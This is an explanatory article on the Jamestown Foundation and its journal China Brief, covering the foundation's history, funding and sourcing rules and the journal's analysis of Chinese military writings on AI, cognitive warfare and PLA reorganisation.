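# The Jamestown Foundation's China Brief and its analysis of Chinese military AI

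## The Jamestown Foundation and how China Brief works

The Jamestown Foundation is a small think tank in Washington, D.C., that publishes research on China, Russia, the countries around them and terrorist groups. William Geimer, an American lawyer, founded it in the early 1980s to help defectors from the Soviet bloc publish their stories. Since 2001 the foundation has published China Brief, a journal whose contributors read Chinese newspapers, laws, speeches and military writings and explain them in English. They regularly cover the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, and its preparation for "intelligentized warfare", the PLA's term for a coming stage of war in which artificial intelligence is used throughout command, weapons and tactics.

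Outsiders cannot inspect those preparations, but they can read what Chinese officers, institutes and purchasing offices publish. China Brief is one of the places where analysts publish their interpretations of this material. The foundation writes mainly for American policymakers, so it matters who pays for the journal and what its editors accept as evidence.

### From defectors to regional monitors

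The foundation grew out of Geimer's work for one client, Arkady Shevchenko. Shevchenko, an undersecretary general of the United Nations, was the highest-ranking Soviet official ever to defect. He defected to the United States in 1978 and ran into legal trouble over his memoirs. *Trouble in Intensive Care* (Speers, 1989) reports that the CIA gave him a short list of lawyers with Geimer's name at the top. Geimer, a well-known Republican fundraiser, took the case for a fee, and the book, *Breaking With Moscow*, became a bestseller.

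William Casey, President Reagan's CIA director, wanted an organisation outside government to look after defectors once the agency had finished debriefing them, and he took the idea to wealthy friends. The Gidwitz family of Chicago, whose businesses included Helene Curtis cosmetics, were the most important of these. They reportedly met Geimer and Shevchenko at a Chicago Cubs baseball game and gave more than $100,000. Speers disliked Geimer and wrote to expose the foundation's troubles, so the story's more colourful details deserve some caution. But Militarist Monitor's *Jamestown Foundation* (2013), a critical profile from a project that tracks advocates of hawkish American policy, also says that Casey backed the venture. Jamestown's own published histories don't mention him.

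Most accounts, including the Jamestown Foundation's own *About Us*, date its founding to 1984, but its current history page gives 1983. Speers's account may explain the difference, as it says the foundation came into being on 2 December 1983 and started work the following year.

Its second famous client was Ion Pacepa, the acting head of Romanian intelligence, whose memoir *Red Horizons* reached Romania by radio and smuggling. Jamestown says that key accusations at the trial of the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu came word for word from the book, and credits itself with a "direct contribution to the downfall of Communism". Its influence is harder to establish than its activities in those years. It acted as literary agent, editor and speakers' bureau, and by 1989 it had 27 book projects under way.

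Speers found from audited accounts that the foundation took in $1.67 million between 1986 and 1988 and spent about $28,000 on research. Geimer told a staff member in 1987 that research "never has been, and never will be, a high priority".

Jamestown had to change when the end of the Soviet bloc cut off its supply of defectors. Between 1995 and 1997 it published *Prism*, a monthly on the post-Soviet states, and it later started periodicals that continuously follow a region or a threat: *Eurasia Daily Monitor* for Russia and its neighbours, *Terrorism Monitor*, and *China Brief*. The foundation still offers Washington inside knowledge of closed societies, but that knowledge now comes mostly from local-language documents and writers who know the places.

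### Presidents, directors and donors

Geimer died in 2002. Glen Howard, who was known for his work on Russia and the Caucasus, led the foundation for the next twenty years. He had been an analyst at the defence contractor SAIC and had run an advocacy committee on Chechnya. Jamestown Foundation (2023) announced Peter Mattis, a China specialist, as Howard's successor at the end of August 2023, and Mattis took over in September. According to Jamestown Foundation's *Staff*, Mattis began as a counterintelligence analyst at the CIA, edited China Brief from 2011 to 2013, and later directed the staff of the Congressional-Executive Commission on China. Just before returning, he worked for the House of Representatives committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party.

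The board draws heavily on the American security establishment. *Jamestown Foundation*, a compilation of the charity's tax returns by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, lists among the directors for 2023 Philip Breedlove, a retired general who commanded NATO's forces in Europe; Michael Vickers, once the Pentagon's senior intelligence official; and two former diplomats, David Stilwell and Matthew Bryza. James G. Gidwitz was also a director in 2023 and appears in earlier returns. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, appears in the returns up to 2021.

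For an organisation with such names on its letterhead, the budget is modest. The returns show the following, in thousands of dollars:

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2011 | 837 | 1,143 | −306 |
| 2012 | 1,572 | 1,090 | +483 |
| 2013 | 980 | 1,371 | −391 |
| 2014 | 1,757 | 1,096 | +661 |
| 2015 | 1,218 | 1,228 | −10 |
| 2016 | 1,630 | 1,384 | +246 |
| 2017 | 927 | 1,221 | −294 |
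| 2018 | 1,443 | 1,150 | +294 |
| 2019 | 1,098 | 1,190 | −92 |
| 2020 | 1,521 | 1,116 | +405 |
| 2021 | 855 | 1,089 | −235 |
| 2022 | 1,585 | 1,155 | +429 |
| 2023 | 620 | 1,610 | −990 |

The foundation runs a deficit in every odd year and a surplus in every even year, plausibly because large donors commit money for two years at a time and it books the whole sum at once, though this can't be confirmed from the figures alone. Over the thirteen years, it had a net surplus of about $199,000 on $16 million of revenue. The 2023 deficit fits the pattern, but at $990,241 it was too large for the pattern to explain. Revenue fell by three-fifths from the year before, while wages below executive level more than tripled, to $404,975, and the foundation paid both an outgoing and an incoming president. It ended the year with net assets of $2.04 million, enough for about fifteen months at the new rate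 of spending.

ProPublica's series stops there. Anyone looking for later returns should search by tax number, 36-3266722, because a different charity, number 46-1416058, is called Jamestown Foundation Inc.

Gifts and grants supply at least 97 percent of revenue in each of these years, but there is little public information about who gives them. On its donations page, the Jamestown Foundation names two supporters, the Smith Richardson Foundation and the Sarah Scaife Foundation, both long-standing funders of conservative causes. Militarist Monitor reports that right-wing foundations gave Jamestown close to $3.5 million between 1985 and 2003, more than $2.9 million of it from Smith Richardson and two Scaife family foundations. Jamestown does not publish a full list of donors or the amounts and dates of their gifts, and American law lets public charities withhold donors' names from the public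 copy of their tax returns.

The more serious omission is that Jamestown says it takes money from companies but does not name them. Speers reported that its sponsors in the 1980s included Lockheed's missile business, and a firm that sells weapons or software to the Pentagon has an obvious interest in alarming accounts of Chinese military progress. Jamestown has also become less explicit about government money. In 2001 it pledged in China Brief that no government money, direct or indirect, supported its work. The journal's funding statement today mentions corporations, foundations and individuals but does not include the pledge. None of this is evidence that a donor has shaped an article, but readers have no way to check.

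### The journal and its rules

China Brief began on 12 July 2001. In the first issue, Arthur Waldron (2001) asked in *China 2001 vs USSR 1981* whether China might surprise the world as the collapse of European communism had a dozen years earlier. He thought the possibility "rather large", though the Party still rules a quarter of a century later. The question was a natural one for Jamestown, given its past. Waldron, a historian at the University of Pennsylvania, later joined the board and directed the journal for years.

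The journal was edited more loosely in its early years than it is now. The issue of 21 November 2001 led with Mei's *How China's Government Is Attempting to Control Chinese Media in America* (2001). The editors identified Mei only as a Chinese scientist at a leading Western university. Mei relayed what employees of a New York newspaper had "told sources", and a pseudonymous profile of the future leader Hu Jintao in the same issue relied partly on "an insider". Writers with family or careers in China had good reason to hide their identities, but readers could not test such claims. The editors billed the publication as a weekly journal of "opinion and analysis", but it was fortnightly from the start, since the tenth issue came nineteen weeks after the first.

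By *Volume XI, Issue 12* (2011), China Brief's masthead had replaced "opinion" with "information". The Jamestown Foundation's current *Submission Guide* goes further and excludes policy recommendations and editorial commentary. Each issue typically has five articles of about 2,000 words and two or three shorter notes. An article opens with an executive summary of three bullet points, written for policymakers who don't have time to read the rest. It must then give a "news peg", which is an event from the previous two weeks with a Chinese-language source, and explain in a sentence or two why the event matters.

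The journal is useful mainly because of its sourcing rules. Authors must base their articles on Chinese-language material, and must link to an official document in preference to a news report about it. They cite each source in the text, by name and date, and print the original Chinese after any quotation so that readers can check the translation. The editors also ask authors to save copies of web pages, because Chinese sites often move or delete them. Contributors may use AI language models for research if they check the results, but may not submit any text written by a model.

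These safeguards are closer to a good newspaper's than to an academic journal's. Authors and editors exchange drafts, but the process has no step for outside referees. The foundation pays an honorarium for each published article and prefers submissions that are timely, novel and relevant to American policy, which favours articles about new slogans or weapons over findings that little has changed. The guide also describes the mission as helping the United States and its partners to understand "our adversaries", so it offers neutrality about facts without being neutral between the United States and those adversaries. The ban on opinion is loosely applied. In China Brief's *Volume 26, Issue 15* (2026), one contributor calls the logic of Taiwan's new restrictions on officials' travel to China "sound".

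That issue, from July 2026, has a typical mix of authors. Staff members wrote three of its nine pieces, and outside contributors and non-resident fellows, including a journalist who had spent years in Shanghai and Taipei, wrote the other six. Some writers stay for decades. Willy Wo-Lap Lam, a specialist in Party politics, wrote for the November 2001 issue, and the Jamestown Foundation's *About China Brief* still lists him as a senior fellow.

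Editors change more often. An early one, Richard D. Fisher Jr., was managing editor and wrote about the Chinese navy (Jamestown Foundation, *Richard D. Fisher, Jr*). Russell Hsiao edited the journal from October 2007 to July 2011, according to his biography from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress (USCC, *Russell Hsiao*). Mattis followed until 2013. David Cohen, a freelance reporter in Beijing, was editor in 2013–2014 (Jamestown Foundation, *David Cohen*), and Peter Wood, a Chinese-language defence researcher, held the job in 2015–2018 (Jamestown Foundation, *Peter Wood*). Matt Schrader probably came next, though his biography gives no dates for his term (Jamestown Foundation, *Matt Schrader*). John Dotson was editor by 2020, when he introduced the journal's coverage of the coronavirus (Dotson 2020, *Spotlight on Analysis*). The current editor is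 Arran Hope, formerly a reporter for the news site The China Project. No editor with known dates lasted four full years, so any continuity in the journal comes from its format and regular writers.

Everything in China Brief is free to read on the foundation's website. Articles appear there individually before the editors collect them into a PDF issue. The foundation also distributes them through the newsletter platform Substack, where nine went out between 4 and 19 November 2025 (Jamestown Foundation, 2025).

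### Reading a closed army from open sources

Open-source analysis uses published material, such as newspapers, journals, tenders and laws, rather than secret intelligence. It suits the study of China because the Party governs through documents. Officials carefully repeat set phrases, known as *tifa*, and a change in wording often signals a change in policy or in someone's standing.

Christopher Nye's article in the July 2026 issue of China Brief illustrates the method. The Party had expelled Ma Xingrui, a member of its ruling Politburo, and Nye compared the official notice with those for every other official of that rank who had fallen under Xi Jinping. All the others had faced at least one political charge, such as leaking secrets or disloyal ambition. Ma's notice listed bribery, favours and poor supervision, but nothing political. Nye inferred that Xi no longer needs a political justification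 to remove a senior figure. Anyone who reads Chinese can verify the comparison from the archived links, but the inference is less certain, because a political charge might have followed later or the case might simply have been about money. Most China Brief articles likewise combine a checkable observation with a more ambitious interpretation that deserves less confidence.

The PLA is harder to study than the Politburo. It is formally the army of the Party, not the state, and takes its orders from the Central Military Commission, a Party body chaired by Xi. It keeps its war plans and operating regulations secret but publishes a lot of theory. Much of the theory by the best-placed writers comes from the Academy of Military Science (AMS) in Beijing, the PLA's leading institute for military thought and doctrine. AMS researchers are close to the people who write the regulations, and foreign analysts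 routinely read the academy's textbooks, including editions of *The Science of Military Strategy*. These books don't have the force of orders, though, and may record either settled doctrine or one side of an argument inside the PLA.

PLA Daily, the force's official newspaper, poses the same problem because it publishes both authoritative statements and individual officers' theorising. When the Party expelled General He Weidong in October 2025, the first announcement cited bribery and abuse of office. A PLA Daily editorial delivered the political verdict a day later, accusing him of undermining Xi's command of the armed forces. Such an editorial carries the leadership's authority, whereas a signed essay in which a colonel imagines how swarms of autonomous drones might decide a battle represents only the colonel's views.

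## What Chinese military writings say about AI and war

Chinese strategists divide their military's modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanized warfare depends on engines and heavy weapons such as tanks, warships and aircraft. In informatized warfare, sensors and networks connect those weapons, so commanders can strike precisely and also fight in space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum. Intelligentized warfare would use AI throughout. At the Party Congress of October 2017, Xi Jinping told the PLA to complete basic mechanization by 2020 and to speed up "intelligentization". The idea has since become the "lodestar" of the PLA's modernisation, according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024).

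The term's scope is less clear. As of 2024 the PLA had published no official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war, and Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), thinks the PLA keeps its definitions vague on purpose. In March 2018 the state news agency Xinhua published one of the fuller definitions, which adds six slogans to the general idea, including "brain-machine fusion" and "unmanned struggle for mastery". China Brief's work on the subject began with Chinese reactions to an American plan.

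### From the Third Offset to AI war games

In 2014 the Pentagon announced the "Third Offset", a programme to restore its technological lead over China and Russia with AI, hypersonic weapons, lasers and advanced computing. In *Chinese Perceptions of the “Third Offset Strategy”*, Wood (2016) collected some Chinese responses. Two air force academics thought America would struggle to keep a lead because technology spreads so easily. Three researchers at a state missile company linked the American interest in "intelligent" weapons to jamming, since Russia had regularly jammed the Ukrainian army's GPS. Wood judged that China was still catching up with the previous generation of American technology, such as stealth aircraft and satellite navigation, but admitted that the question needed a fuller study of authoritative texts.

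The Jamestown Foundation's *China & the Third Offset* collects Wood's article and six others. Four of the six are about quantum technology. Only one, Elsa Kania's July 2017 article on drone swarms, is mainly about AI, which was then one of several worrying technologies.

In *Learning Without Fighting*, published in China Brief in April 2019, Kania described how the PLA was turning to war games against computer opponents to make up for its lack of combat experience. The PLA has not fought a war since 1979, and there is much anxiety in China about "peace disease". Chinese strategists had watched DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeat the world's best players of the board game Go, and concluded that a machine could invent better stratagems than a person.

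In September 2017 the PLA's National Defense University hosted a forum at which Prophet 1.0, a program from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, beat human teams seven to one without human help. It won again that December, three to one. The following April, at a contest run by a state rocket-building academy, an "AI commander program" called Xiao Yi reportedly won six to two. Scored matches are firmer evidence than an essay about the future, but Kania took the scores from Chinese media and one of the organisers, and warned that a real battlefield is far more complex than a game. Kania judged that the PLA was still speculating and experimenting.

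### One essay, read closely

Most Chinese writing on intelligentized warfare includes no scores. A typical example is an essay that Li Minghai of PLA Daily published in January 2019. Brent Eastwood, a lecturer at George Washington University and a former infantry officer, examined it in *A Smarter Battlefield?* for China Brief early that year.

Li predicts that unmanned systems will greatly shorten the cycle in which a unit observes, judges, decides and acts. In Li's view, the side with better algorithms can forecast the battle quickly and accurately, work out the best way to fight it, and so achieve "winning before the war". Li calls this contest the "algorithm game" and expects quantum computers to supply the computing power for it, proposing new plans whenever the enemy's situation changes. Li also describes a "cloud brain" that would connect combat units to an intelligent network that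 also handles decisions and weapons control.

These are all predictions. Eastwood points out that Li does not define the network, explain how an ordinary soldier would use it, or give concrete steps towards building it.

Eastwood starts drawing his own inferences when he connects Li's essay to an earlier one by two Chinese researchers, Shen Shoulin and Zhang Guoning, on "cognitive confrontation", in which each side tries to understand the battle faster than the other and to damage the other's understanding. Eastwood reads the algorithm game as a means to that end and as an attempt to lift what Clausewitz called the fog of war. That reading is fair, since the two essays have similar ideas. But he also concludes that such theorists "are creating an underlying strategic doctrine", which a few articles in official media can't support. Their publication shows that editors found the ideas acceptable,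 but not that the Central Military Commission adopted them. Eastwood also accepts too readily that quantum computing would help. Quantum machines are faster only at certain kinds of problem, and a commander who fails to predict a battle usually lacks reliable information about an enemy who is hiding and lying, which more computing power doesn't provide.

The article ends with a warning that the cloud brain "may be many decades away from real implementation". Seven years later, that estimate looks too long for one part of Li's vision, software that sifts intelligence and helps to plan attacks. Liu reports in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* that a 2026 PLA Daily commentary declared a "turning point" in AI-driven warfare, because the American and Israeli campaign against Iran was the first to integrate AI into the entire cycle of operations. PLA units have also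 invited bids for systems that use the Chinese language model DeepSeek.

However, the armed forces in that campaign were not Chinese, and the commentary was urging the PLA to move faster. None of this amounts to a single network that makes decisions for every unit and weapon. On 30 July 2026, Xi told a Politburo study session that the PLA should "gradually build an intelligent military system", according to *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026). He also called for more military use of unmanned technology and further work on network information systems. Xi had first demanded faster intelligentization almost nine years earlier, and the word "gradually" suggests that he thinks much of the work remains.

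### New quality combat forces

By late 2025 the PLA had adopted another phrase, "new quality combat forces", and official writers were promoting it. Arran Hope, China Brief's editor, traced its history in *New Quality Combat Forces Underpin Military Modernization*. The phrase means military capability that comes from emerging technology. The usual English word "forces" is a little misleading because it suggests particular units.

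The term's meaning has changed with trends in military thinking. In 2015 a People's Daily writer defined it as combat capability "based on information systems", which is close to informatized warfare. In December 2025, scholars from the AMS and the Nanjing Political Academy used it for something much more ambitious. They wrote that decisions were moving from "carbon-based" to "silicon-based" and even towards a "human-out-of-the-loop" model, in which machines act without a person's approval. They wanted algorithms at every stage of the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to destroying it, and promised "victory before the battle begins", almost exactly as Li had in 2019.

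Hope's best evidence is that Party and military writers repeat Xi's wording. In March 2024 Xi called for new quality combat forces and "new quality productive forces", the economic equivalent, to reinforce each other. The same wording reappeared in the Party's recommendations for the next five-year plan, in a commentary by General Zhang Youxia, then a vice-chair of the Central Military Commission, and in essays by PLA scholars. Hope reasonably infers from this repetition that the leadership attaches great importance to joining economic and military strength.

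Zhang's commentary establishes a priority but gives no evidence of performance. In it, he complained of "redundant and fragmented efforts" and of work detached from actual combat. Hope sees a tension between steady technical progress and an officer corps weakened by corruption and purges.

### Operations against the mind

Related writings discuss how to disrupt the enemy's decisions, whereas Li's algorithms were supposed to improve the PLA's own. These writings build on an older framework, the Three Warfares, which Kania explained in August 2016 in China Brief's *The PLA’s Latest Strategic Thinking on the Three Warfares*. Public opinion warfare uses the media to weaken an opponent's will and keep one's own side united. Psychological warfare attacks the enemy's morale and decisions and tries to split the enemy into factions. Legal warfare uses domestic and international law to make China's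 actions look legitimate and its opponent's actions look unlawful.

Kania's example was China's response when an international tribunal ruled against it over the South China Sea in 2016. Chinese officials disputed the tribunal's authority, state media called the case a "farce", and H-6K bombers flew patrols over the disputed waters.

The Three Warfares have a firmer official basis than intelligentized warfare. PLA regulations of 2003 and 2010 assigned them to the department for political work, and the Central Military Commission approved guidelines for each in 2005. Those guidelines are secret, so Kania relied on three military textbooks and cautioned in a note that these were not official doctrine.

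In *Cognitive Domain Operations*, Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2019) described a concept that was developing from this framework. Cognitive domain operations use information to influence how an adversary thinks, from public opinion in peacetime to commanders' decisions in war. Their goal is "mind superiority", by analogy with superiority at sea or in the air.

The idea of a cognitive domain started in America, where a 2001 Pentagon report distinguished it from the physical and information domains. By 2005 Chinese authors were applying the term to wartime decision-making. From 2013 to 2016 they used it mainly to express a fear that the Party might be the next target of Washington, which they believed had used social media to start revolutions such as the Arab Spring. PLA writers then saw that they could use the same methods against foreign populations.

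The new concept therefore extends beyond the Three Warfares to whole societies and the mental processes behind opinions and decisions. It also relies much more on technology. In 2018, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology listed six technologies the concept would need, including ways to measure an adversary's psychological state, disturb it with light or microwaves, and plant subliminal messages. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Smith (2024) describe the concept as a "technologically-driven update" to the Three Warfares in *Cognitive Domain Operations Against Vietnam Hint at Broader Ambitions*.

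AI is supposed to make this kind of influence cheaper, faster and better fitted to its audience. The most telling texts come from Base 311, the PLA's main psychological warfare unit, then part of the Strategic Support Force. Its engineers wrote in 2018 that China needed better language processing and deep learning to imitate voices, spread propaganda and analyse the mood of internet users. In June 2019, members of the unit co-wrote an article proposing that the PLA replace "sockpuppets", fake accounts run by people, with software that writes posts and chooses when and how to publish them.

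The 2024 article adds translation to this list. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Smith found that students at the PLA's Information Engineering University had been working since at least 2019 on collections of foreign text for training translation software. One student, who translated part of a Vietnamese military book, said the purpose was to "better conduct cognitive domain operations against Vietnam".

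What an operational unit writes about its own equipment is a good guide to what it wants, and the Base 311 articles are among the strongest evidence of intent that China Brief has found in Chinese writings. The engineers writing in 2018 also admitted that the PLA had done "little research" on equipment for operating on mainstream social networks. The evidence of use is weaker. Beauchamp-Mustafaga names Taiwan's 2018 elections as the best case, but the claim that the Strategic Support Force led the interference comes from anonymous Taiwanese officials, and other researchers suspected Party departments or private contractors. His article is least convincing where it cites unexplained illnesses at the American consulate in Guangzhou as an indication that China was already using such weapons, since he acknowledges that nobody had blamed a particular country for the illnesses.

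The Vietnam thesis needs similar care. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Smith call it "unusually authoritative", but it is a master's thesis, and a student at a military university has an incentive to connect a translation exercise to a fashionable mission. It shows what the PLA trains its linguists to think about, but it does not reveal an operation. Several of the theses also describe having too little foreign text to train on, and some of the work relied on Google Translate and DeepL. This is probably less of an obstacle now, because large language models translate well.

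New terms in PLA writing can be new labels for older ideas. In *PLA Social Media Warfare and the Cognitive Domain*, Smith and Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2023) found PLA authors who called the 2003 American invasion of Iraq the first case of "social media warfare", though social media did not yet exist. Earlier Chinese articles had used the same war as an example of public opinion warfare. The two analysts state that social media warfare "does not represent PLA doctrine". SCSP, a Washington think tank, leaves open in *Decoding China's AI-Powered 'Algorithmic Cognitive Warfare'* (2024) whether the PLA can fully use the tools that PLA writers propose.

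### What larger samples add

A China Brief article usually relies on a few texts that its author has chosen. This is a weakness because there are thousands to choose from, and the most striking ones are the most tempting to quote. CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* (2021), from another Washington think tank, cites a Chinese author who expects Star Wars to "become a reality", but notes that such writings are not authoritative.

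Major General Hu Xiaofeng, who led the war-gaming work that Kania described, co-wrote the PLA Daily essay *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* with Rong Ming. The essay is about AI that matches people across most tasks. Its English translator says that when Hu writes on the subject "it is not futurism". Hu's record is a good reason to read the essay, but it doesn't make its forecasts more certain.

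Other researchers have tried to reduce the problem of selection by reading more. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025), a Japanese colonel, reviewed about 370 military theory articles that PLA Daily published in 2023. He found that the writers expected AI to change four things above all: battlefield awareness, command decisions, unmanned weapons and cognitive domain operations. So the themes China Brief picked out are central. But the writers also discussed malfunctions, biased data, ethical problems and enemy manipulation of AI systems, and Takagi concludes that the PLA knows it may be expecting too much.

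A later sample of texts is more practical. For the RAND paper *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles published in 16 journals and newspapers between January 2024 and July 2025. The writers were concerned with fitting AI into every part of the kill chain, sharing information between services, getting several AI agents to work together, and moving data. They also often discussed logistics. Wang and colleagues found that the writers increasingly recognized that integration is difficult and may give an enemy new weaknesses to attack.

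Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020–2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA authors wrote 20 of these, defence-industry researchers wrote 16, and civilian academics wrote most of the rest. Most of these writers thought the United States was ahead. Naval academy authors reported that the PLA still kept some of its data on paper and seldom digitised it. Other complaints bear directly on Li's algorithm game. China has no recent combat data on which to train a system that predicts battles, and its exercises are less intense than war, so a model that does well in training may fail in combat. The writers also worried about poor sensors, fragile communications, and AI whose reasoning no commander can follow.

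Such doubts appear in 45 percent of the articles. But Bresnick counted a recommendation to develop some technology as evidence that China lacked it, because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. That is sensible, though it may make the authors look more pessimistic than they were. He also cautions that their perceptions may not match reality, and he makes no claim about their influence. The sample ends in 2022, before most of the recent progress in AI.

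The PLA's leaders have also criticised its theorists. Tang (2026), in *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare*, analysed the Regulations on Military Theory Work, which took effect on 1 March 2026. The PLA has not released the full text, so Tang relied on Xinhua's announcement, a defence ministry spokesperson's explanation and a series in PLA Daily. Units are to report where existing theory fails them. The PLA will award research projects by open competition or assign them directly, and experts, peers and likely users will judge the results. According to PLA Daily, the faults that the rules should cure include "self-directed agendas, shortsightedness, and exaggeration". These faults are a reason for foreign readers to be careful when quoting PLA essays on AI.

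The regulations also order more study of how armies win informatized and intelligentized wars, which suggests that the theory remains unsettled. Tang goes further, arguing that because new theory takes time to reach the troops, the PLA probably has no plans for military operations, including an invasion of Taiwan, in the next one to two years. The evidence is too weak to support this conclusion. Governments can go to war before their doctrine is settled, and the PLA could want better theory whatever its plans for Taiwan.

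The theorists also disagree, most sharply over whether a person must make the final decision. The AMS and Nanjing scholars whom Hope quotes saw command moving beyond human control, but PLA Daily has regularly printed the opposite view. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for phrases that leave the final decision or responsibility with a human commander. The number of articles with such phrases rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

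Much of that increase reflects growth in AI coverage overall. Articles about AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, so relative to all AI coverage, the reassurances rose from about 4.7 to 6.1 percent. Lim acknowledges that the keyword search counts phrases and doesn't distinguish a serious argument from a ritual sentence. But because the Central Military Commission controls the newspaper, the pattern is good evidence of the position that the PLA wants its officers to hear.

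Lim connects it to the purges. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, whose commentary Hope had quoted, and of Liu Zhenli, the chief of joint staff. That left the commission with only Xi and a discipline inspector who has never led troops in the field. Lim argues that Xi distrusts his commanders and hopes machines will compensate for them, while the PLA insists that experienced commanders are irreplaceable. The explanation is plausible, but the word counts cannot establish Xi's motives or how much authority the PLA's actual systems leave to their operators.

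## What organisation, policy and purchasing records show

China Brief's contributors have used records of reorganisation and purchasing, such as job titles, unit numbers and tenders, to work out which parts of the PLA would run its AI, which civilian industries might supply it, and what military units have asked to buy. These records are firmer evidence than essays about intelligentized warfare, which an officer can write without having any unit, budget or equipment to fight it with.

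### Reconstructing the Strategic Support Force

On 31 December 2015 Xi Jinping created the Strategic Support Force, which brought together most of the PLA's units for space, cyber and electronic warfare. The force handled many of the satellites and networks and much of the intercepted data that military AI needs. The leadership said little about it. Xi called it a "new-type combat force", and the defence ministry did not list its units.

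In February 2016, China Brief published *The Strategic Support Force*, an early attempt by John Costello, an American analyst and navy veteran, to work out what the force would do. He relied mainly on interviews that officers and military commentators had given to Chinese media. The most useful was with Rear Admiral Yin Zhuo, who sat on two military advisory committees for cybersecurity. Yin said the force would track targets, run navigation and reconnaissance satellites, and attack and defend in cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum. Costello matched these tasks to departments of the PLA's old General Staff and predicted which would move to the new force.

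Costello had better evidence ten months later, when he published an update under the same main title, *The Strategic Support Force* (Costello, 2016). He tracked the five-digit numbers that the PLA uses as cover names for units, and looked for officers whose affiliations had changed and research institutes that had a new parent organisation. The institutes were especially informative because the PLA was moving whole organisations, an approach Costello called "bricks not clay". Two institutes that had reported directly to the cyber espionage headquarters were now part of the new force, so he inferred that the headquarters had moved as well.

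His February forecasts did fairly well:

| Part of the old headquarters | Forecast in February 2016 | What later evidence showed |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber espionage (Third Department) | Would move | Moved |
| Electronic warfare (Fourth Department) | Would move | Moved, and joined the cyber units |
| Intelligence (Second Department) | Would probably move | Mostly stayed with the joint staff, but its satellite reconnaissance bureau moved |
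| Military networks (Informatization Department) | Would move entirely | Mostly stayed in 2016, but network units moved in 2017–2019 |
| Space launch centres | Left open | Moved |

Costello acknowledged in December that the Informatization Department had not moved as he had predicted. He had also expected the core of the space force to come from the General Staff, but most of its units came from the General Armament Department, which ran the launch centres.

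The December article separated confirmed moves from guesses. One guess, a separate department for electromagnetic warfare, did not come true. Another was that the Central Military Commission might create a "Joint Information Support Force" to run the military's networks. In April 2024 it created an Information Support Force with almost the same role, though by then the network units had been in the Strategic Support Force for several years.

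Costello and McReynolds (2018), in *China's Strategic Support Force*, described the force as also including most of the PLA's psychological warfare capabilities. This remains doubtful. Dahm (2024), in *A Disturbance in the Force*, another China Brief article, warns that Western analysts have probably overstated the force's role in psychological operations. Base 311, the psychological warfare unit, seems to have worked only against Taiwan, and Dahm found very little evidence that the force controlled such operations against the United States or anyone else.

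### Why the force disappeared

The PLA abolished the Strategic Support Force on 19 April 2024. Dahm estimates that it had 200,000 to 250,000 people, at least a tenth of the active PLA. Its main parts now report directly to the Central Military Commission:

- The Aerospace Force launches and controls satellites and carries out reconnaissance from space.
- The Cyberspace Force handles cyber espionage, cyberattack and electronic warfare.
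- The Information Support Force runs military networks and probably defends them.

China Brief published two explanations of the change. In *Planned Obsolescence*, Costello and Joe McReynolds argued that the force was probably a temporary organisation where scattered units could mature until they could stand alone. Their best evidence was its odd chain of command. The staff department, which was supposed to direct operations, had the same rank as the space and cyber departments below it, and the PLA never built the mid-level headquarters where the two could have worked together. They thought that scandals might have hastened the force's end. Its commander had reportedly come under investigation, and the United States had shot down a Chinese spy balloon in 2023. Dahm was less certain and suggested a mixture of corruption, infighting and the search for efficiency.

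Joel Wuthnow, of the American National Defense University, disagrees with the first explanation. In *A New Step in China's Military Reform* (2025), he points out that the PLA had never before set up a major headquarters as a temporary measure, and that its logistics force managed without an incubator. The commander later reappeared and had not been charged. Wuthnow thinks the force had become a layer of management that coordinated little and kept information from Xi.

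Wuthnow's account is more convincing. The weak staff department and the separate space and cyber units fit a failed merger as well as a planned break-up, and Xi's speech at the founding suggested that he expected the force to last. *Planned Obsolescence* infers what the PLA intended in 2015 mostly from what it did nine years later. But Wuthnow also has to guess, because the PLA has given no reason for breaking up the force.

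The Information Support Force matters most for AI, because software can't advise commanders without compatible networks and shared data. Wuthnow cites a PLA senior colonel who complained that units still had incompatible hardware and software. The colonel claimed that commanders in past wars spent 85 percent of their time processing information and 15 percent considering operations, and that networked command systems would reverse the proportions. The new force is responsible for fixing such problems, but an organisation chart can't show whether it has.

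### Military-civil fusion and the civilian economy

Much of the technology that these forces want comes from civilian companies. Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of making civilian technology, firms and research serve the military, and vice versa. American officials and analysts often use the phrase, but Chinese planners now use it much less. Hope found that it appears in neither the 14th Five-Year Plan (2021–2025) nor the Party's recommendations for the 15th, which refer instead to an integrated "national strategic system and capabilities".

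The policy's aim remains the same under its new name. The recommendations call for civilian and military standards to be shared and for major infrastructure to meet defence requirements. Hope draws on work by Liza Tobin, Addis Goldman and Katherine Kurata, who see the newer phrase as describing an intensified effort to use all of the state's resources for national goals. An analyst who searched only for "military-civil fusion" would wrongly conclude that the policy had faded.

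China Brief has sometimes applied the label "military–civil fusion" too freely. *New Military–Civil Fusion Body for PRC Robotics Ecosystem* (Cheung, 2025) describes a national committee on technical standards for humanoid robots. Its members include Huawei, the AI company SenseTime and universities with PLA links. Common standards could make it easier for the PLA to buy civilian robots later, but membership of the committee does not show that a company or university is developing military robots.

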